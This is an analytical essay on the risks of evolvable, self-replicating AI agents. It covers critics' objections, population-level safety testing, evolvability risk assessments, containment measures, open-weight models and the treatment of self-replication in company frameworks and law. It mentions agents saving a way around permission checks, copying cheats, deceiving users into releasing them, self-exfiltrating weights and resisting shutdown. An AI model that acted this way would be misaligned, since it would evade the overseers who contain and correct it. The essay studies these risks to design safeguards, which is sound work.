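Boudry objects that precaution also causes harm. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose air pollution kills people. Opposition to genetically modified crops delayed Golden Rice, which could have prevented blindness from vitamin A deficiency. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although Covid-19 itself caused far more clots. Boudry acknowledges that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts something like it for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

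A comparison of costs and benefits can take both points into account. If a measure costs *C* per year and reduces the yearly probability of a catastrophe with damage *L* by Δ*p*, it is worthwhile when

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

A measure that costs $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, which is why Müller and colleagues want to act without waiting. But cheap measures require much less evidence than expensive ones, because a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify them. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would cost society little.

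Müller and colleagues also find it alarming that Hendrycks, an AI safety expert, shares their intuition. His agreement adds little evidence, since his evolutionary reasoning is much the same as theirs. Boudry questions how relevant AI expertise is, because judging what it means for a system to have goals also takes knowledge of psychology and biology. That objection is fair for many AI forecasts but weak against Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists.

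#### The "Wuhan moment"

The original Perspective asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry took this as a claim that a dangerous replicator might soon emerge, and objected that the coronavirus had a long evolutionary history in wild animals. Müller and colleagues agree about the virus's history but reply that Boudry misinterpreted them. They say the similarity is that people knew all the conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic and could have limited them with stricter regulation.

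Boudry is not convinced. Banning markets that sell exotic animals would have been sensible, but it would only have lowered the risk. Many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to come from influenza, and nobody could have predicted the particular mutations that made SARS-CoV-2 so successful.

Boudry's original reading was natural, because the question ended a passage about uncontrolled evolution leading to catastrophe and asked whether "we" were getting closer. The later explanation is easier to defend but claims less, since it concerns only what regulation could prevent, not how soon a disaster might happen. Boudry's reply about mutations overlooks that regulators can close a route, such as a market or a laboratory with poor safety, without knowing which virus would have come through it. The same applies to AI, although "all conceivable routes" is an exaggeration in both cases.

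### A new major transition in evolution?

In the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also suggest that evolvable AI could change the units and substrates of evolution and become "Life 2.0". They see some features of a major evolutionary transition already, as AI systems become more complex, adapters and merged models provide new forms of heredity, and teams of agents begin to work as larger units.

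They treat the claim with caution. The Brighter Side of News reports that they name two thresholds AI has not crossed, since humans still maintain the systems and companies' deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. They also note that AI is not alive under NASA's definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Hintze drops the word "chemical" and argues that the small self-replicating models qualify, as viruses and digital organisms do. Whether they count as alive does not affect how much damage they could cause.

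The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks doubts that the visible trends are evidence of a major transition. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), he points out that growing complexity and new ways of handling information also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. Only seven or eight major transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years. Brooks thinks a new realm of intelligent life would count as another, and that a close partnership between humans and machines might too.

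Paul Rainey, another evolutionary biologist, examines that partnership in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Some major transitions change how organisms store and pass on information. Rainey focuses on those that also produce a new, higher-level unit of selection, and considers whether humans and AI could together become one evolutionary individual. The cells of animals and plants began in a similar way, when one microbe started living inside another and its descendants became mitochondria, which now reproduce only as part of the cell.

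For this to happen with AI, variation, heredity and reproduction would have to operate on the combination of human and machine. Using AI every day would not be enough. Suppose every child received a copy of a parent's AI assistant, and the assistant had no other way to spread. An assistant that helped its family raise more children would then leave more copies than one that harmed its family. The human and AI lineages would have a shared interest, as a cell and its mitochondria largely do.

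Companies today give the same AI assistant to millions of unrelated people and replace its model within months or a few years, while a human generation takes more than 25 years. A popular assistant can therefore spread whether or not its users have children. Users also switch between assistants, and developers copy useful features from each other, so the human and AI lineages would separate even if parents passed their assistants on to their children.

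Rainey's transition would take at least several human generations, so it is very unlikely to happen before AGI. It would not necessarily be bad for people either, since both partners in such a transition can benefit. A transition to independent AI life would be more threatening, but the three premises do not require it. Rabies kills people without being part of any major transition, and an AI replicator that still needed human power stations could also do serious harm.

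## Assessing and limiting the capacity to evolve

AI companies usually test a model before they release it and rely on the results until they change the model. That is reasonable for a system that stays the same, but in a population of agents that copy themselves and pass on their differences, the mix of agents can change even if no individual agent does.

### Why testing one system is not enough

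Suppose a population contains two variants of an agent. Variant A causes harm in 1% of its tasks and variant B in 10%, but B leaves 10% more copies per generation. B starts as 1% of the population, so the average rate of harm is 1.1%. After 50 generations B makes up about 54% of the population and the average has risen to about 5.9%, although no agent has changed. If each copy of B also handled twice as many tasks as a copy of A, the average would be 7.3%.

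If a regulator had approved these agents on condition that the average stayed below 2%, the population would break the limit in the 27th generation. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, calls this "certificate expiry" and argues that a safety guarantee has to cover both the agents evaluators examined and the populations selection can produce.

Testing more agents at the start would not solve the problem. A random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no copy of B, and even testing every agent would show acceptable average harm. Tracking each variant's share of the population gives an earlier warning than measuring average harm. After ten generations, average harm has risen only from 1.1% to 1.2%, but B's share has grown from 1% to 2.6%.

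Chance also matters if the population is small. Among 100 agents, a variant at 1% is a single copy, and even with a 10% advantage it would have about an 82% chance of dying out early. A forecast that ignores chance can be badly wrong, so Cadotte recommends estimating long-run harm from the probability that each variant takes over.

Cadotte also proves that a population can grow in three situations where tests of its parts would suggest that it must shrink. The numbers in the first two examples are invented:

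- Continuing supply: monitors remove unauthorised copies so quickly that each leaves only 0.5 successors, but in each generation the authorised agents produce one new unauthorised copy per 1,000 agents. With 10,000 authorised agents, the number of unauthorised copies settles at 20. If the authorised population grows by 10% per generation, the unauthorised one eventually grows just as fast.
- Interaction: one type of agent is good at finding servers and another at installing software. Each leaves 0.8 successors per copy when it is alone and 1.2 when the other type is present.
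- Changing rules: agents run on laptops or servers and last one generation. Under one rule, a laptop agent makes two copies on servers and a server agent makes none. Under the other, a server agent makes two copies on laptops and a laptop agent makes none. Either rule alone ends the population within two generations, but alternating them can double it every generation.

These results come from mathematical models, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The first seems the most relevant in practice, since companies are running more and more agents, and even a small, constant escape rate per agent would produce a growing number of escapes.

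#### What to test instead

Gong and colleagues propose assessing a self-improving system at four levels: its state at one moment, each update it accepts, its trajectory over many updates, and its lineage, meaning the systems that inherit something from it. In their example, a coding agent saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. A test of the agent's state might miss the skill if no task calls for it. A review of updates could catch it when the agent saves it, and a study of the lineage would show which other agents received it. Studying the lineage matters because deleting the skill from the first agent doesn't remove it from the others.

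Safety tests also have to keep up with the system as it evolves. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) points out that evidence about a system's alignment goes out of date as the system changes. It argues that such a system cannot be safe, fast and highly novel at once, so developers have to limit one of the three. In the experiments described earlier, ELITE produced ten generations of coding agents in 4.9 hours. If a safety test took eight hours and the program did not wait for it, the results would describe an agent from 16 generations earlier.

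### The evolvability risk assessment

Rana and Singh think the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to use in regulation until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks that developers already make. It would ask whether an AI system, including the software and services around the model, has five properties:

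- Replication: it can copy itself or start new instances.
- Heritable persistence: its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies carry over.
- Variation: it can change through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making tools or modifying itself.
- Selection: rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or success at evading controls favour some versions over others.
- Access to an environment: it can use browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or the procedures of an institution.

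The first four correspond closely to Lewontin's conditions. The fifth affects whether the process could continue without the developer, but it is not a condition for evolution.

The table applies the assessment to two hypothetical agents that run on the same model. One is an ordinary coding agent that starts fresh each session. The other keeps notes and writes its own tools, which it reuses in later sessions.

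| Property | Ordinary coding agent | Agent that revises its memory and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Starts temporary helpers, which end with the task | The same, but colleagues also duplicate its folder |
| Heritable persistence | Almost none, since each session loads the company's files | Yes, in its notes and tools |
| Variation | Only when the company releases an update | After almost every task |
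| Selection | Between the company's releases, not between sessions | Yes, if colleagues duplicate the agents that work best |
| Environment | Command line and project files | Command line, project files and the internet |

An ordinary agent with a command line can do a great deal of damage, but its sessions do not form a lineage. A possible exception is a coding agent that can edit the instruction file stored with its project. Many coding agents read such a file, so edits made in one session can affect the next. An assessor who looked only at the agent's own memory would miss this route.

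The second agent has all five properties once colleagues start to duplicate it. This is still a breeder scenario, because people decide which folders to copy, and a company could reasonably allow it. If somebody gave the agent a payment card and permission to rent servers, it could make the copies itself, and the assessment would have to start again even though the model, notes and tools were the same. The main advantage of assessing a whole deployment instead of a model is that the assessment covers changes like this.

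Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, so that an investigator could find out where a variant came from. The records would cover system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, deployment settings and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. In the example with variants A and B, the records would let an investigator count the copies of each.

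Finally, they would make release depend on six requirements:

- The agent cannot obtain cloud computing on its own.
- It cannot deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant has a digital signature, which identifies it, and the developer can revoke it.
- It runs in a sandbox.
- An independent system logs its high-risk uses of tools.
- It passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance, including in situations unlike those it met in training.

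These are yes-or-no conditions, so they are easy to audit, but they are not quite the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh ask for. The proposal does not set a maximum reproduction number, for example, or specify how many of the five properties should trigger the requirements. Nearly every commercial product undergoes some kind of selection, and agents need access to an environment to be useful, so those two properties will rarely distinguish one agent from another. Whether the properties interact matters more. Evaluators could test this by copying an agent before and after it learns something, checking whether the difference persists in the copies, and measuring whether it affects how many further copies people or agents make.

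### Proposed limits on copying, heredity and selection

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to interrupt the evolutionary process itself. According to The Brighter Side of News, their measures fall into three main groups:

- Replication: a human has to approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself.
- Heredity: developers record the origin of adapters and merged models, and somebody reviews them.
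- Selection: routine tests make deception costly, so that deceptive variants do not gain from it.

They also call for licences, staged releases, audits, stronger safeguards against abuse, ways for people to override a system, and more research on how models work internally. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want above all to keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

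Containment does not require absolute control. As the discussion of imperfect containment showed, a replicator dies out if people keep the reproduction number of every variant below 1. According to Cadotte's first result, people must also limit how often authorised agents produce unauthorised copies. Two imperfect limits can therefore be enough, provided that somebody measures both.

Human approval of every copy would also be expensive. Suppose a company's coding agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and starts 20 helpers for each. If each approval took one minute, the company would need about 42 people approving helpers for eight hours a day. It would be much cheaper to approve a quota of temporary helpers that end with the task and pass nothing on, and to require individual approval only for copies that last.

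To control heredity, developers could go as far as allowing only exact copies of agents. Some of Hintze's populations stopped evolving because they had disabled their own mutation, and developers could impose the same limit from outside by having servers reject any agent whose files did not match a signed original. Selection could still act on existing differences, and exact copies of a dangerous agent would be as dangerous as the original. The rule would also stop agents from passing on what they had learned, and the ability to do that is one of the main reasons to build agents with memories.

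*Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the Perspective, reports the advice that researchers run evolving systems only in a sandbox and release a result only after people have tested and understood it. It also raises the possibility that a system prone to deception might trick its users into releasing it. Ofria's digital organisms show that such deception would not require a plan. Ofria's solution was to track copying rates along each line of descent, which is a good argument for keeping lineage records.

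### Can the limits work for open-weight models?

A developer that hosts its own model can refuse to start a copy, and can stop every agent that depends on the model, including replicas, by switching off its servers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can shut down all the copies this way. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested mainly open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*.

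Most of the proposed limits therefore have to come before release. A developer could assess the model's evolvability with typical agent software attached, give access to a small group first, and withhold the weights if the model could replicate with little help. This works only once per model, and only if every developer of sufficiently capable models does it.

After a model is released, only other companies can still control its spread. A cloud provider can check who is renting a server. A public library of models can require uploaders to name the parent models and remove a dangerous variant from its own site. But a developer's decision to revoke a model's signature has no effect on a machine whose owner does not check signatures, and the owners of hijacked TV boxes do not know that an AI model is running on them.

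Reviewing every descendant by hand would be a large task. Laufer and colleagues' data covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, which would take about 930 person-years to review at one hour each, and people keep uploading more. Automatic checks would take far less work, but an uploader can leave out a parent model or invent one. It would be more realistic to review in detail only the models that many people download or that come with software for running agents.

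The largest drawback might be giving up open release altogether. Researchers would lose the ability to study and modify the models, and users would depend on a few companies. Central control of AI reproduction would also give whoever held it a great deal of power, which is a serious objection to making it absolute. The case for restricting open weights is therefore strongest for models that come close to replicating without help, and weak for the many others.

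### What the critics would accept

Boudry endorses the proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, because a self-replicating system can do great damage after enough rounds of selection even if it has no desires. Boudry is also open to regulating other unacceptable AI risks, as governments regulate dangerous virus research. However, Boudry objects to the precautionary principle as a general justification and does not endorse central control of all AI reproduction.

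The two sides in this debate therefore agree on the least burdensome measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. It would deprive the public of very little, because few legitimate uses require an agent that spreads without anyone's permission. It would also close a gap in laws against hacking, which already cover a worm that breaks into computers but may not cover an agent that honestly rents a server, pays the bill and copies itself there. A release is hard to define, however. Somebody who publishes a capable open-weight model has not released a self-replicating agent, although another person might need only a short set of instructions to make one from it.

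*Instrumental succession*, by contrast, recommends enabling AI systems to improve themselves with humans in the loop, planning when people should give up particular oversight roles, and avoiding unnecessary technical blocks, including those on communication between AI systems. It also argues that governments should regulate the incentives of the companies and states that control AI, not only the behaviour of AI systems.

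The point about incentives complements the proposals of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, because in a breeder scenario companies set the selection criteria. The advice on communication is harder to reconcile with Vaid's experiments, in which many agents copied a cheat from a shared record of each other's work. Cutting off communication would lose the benefits of teamwork, but recording and filtering what agents pass to each other seems a necessary block.

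### How company frameworks treat self-replication

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Pan, Dai and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic place self-replication at the highest level of risk. Since 2024, all three companies have given it a less distinct place in their frameworks.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities in general. Reaching it would require more evaluation but not automatically trigger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, does not include self-replication among its four categories of catastrophic risk, which are two levels of help with chemical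 and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of eight main ways a model could commit sabotage. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible, based mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

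The policy's commitments have also changed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace.

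That reasoning applies especially to replicators, since one careless release could start a population. But it supports binding rules, because a voluntary policy cannot restrain the least careful developer.

OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 tracked "model autonomy", and Pan, Dai and colleagues note that its critical risks included self-replication with minimal human instruction. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting a fixed threshold that would require safeguards. It continued to track cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, which overlap with replication but do not cover an agent that rents its servers legally.

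Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this separate level and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 the company extended that approach to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

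These changes are defensible because replication is harmful mainly in combination with other abilities, and a company can prevent its own model from escaping by securing the weights. But a general category for sabotage or autonomy focuses attention on what one model might do, whereas Rana and Singh ask whether its copies could become a lineage. The frameworks also cover only each company's own models, and the small open-weight models in recent replication experiments often came from other developers.

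### Chinese and European rules

China's binding rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, deal mainly with content, data and the duties of providers. Self-replication appears instead in the AI Safety Governance Framework, official guidance that is not legally binding. The first version, from September 2024, listed self-replication among the ways AI might escape human control, along with acquiring outside resources and seeking power. The second, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles.

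The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names models that make copies of themselves as a possible systemic risk. It does so in a recital, a passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must assess the risk of losing control of their most capable models, and the code lists self-replication among the capabilities they should consider. The code sets no limit on replication and does not require lineage records.

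The duties on systemic risk apply to open-weight models too, but a model that can replicate may be too small to meet the compute threshold. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 14 billion parameters, the smallest size that replicated in the Fudan tests, would therefore need about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 18 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model individually, but someone would first have to discover that it could replicate.
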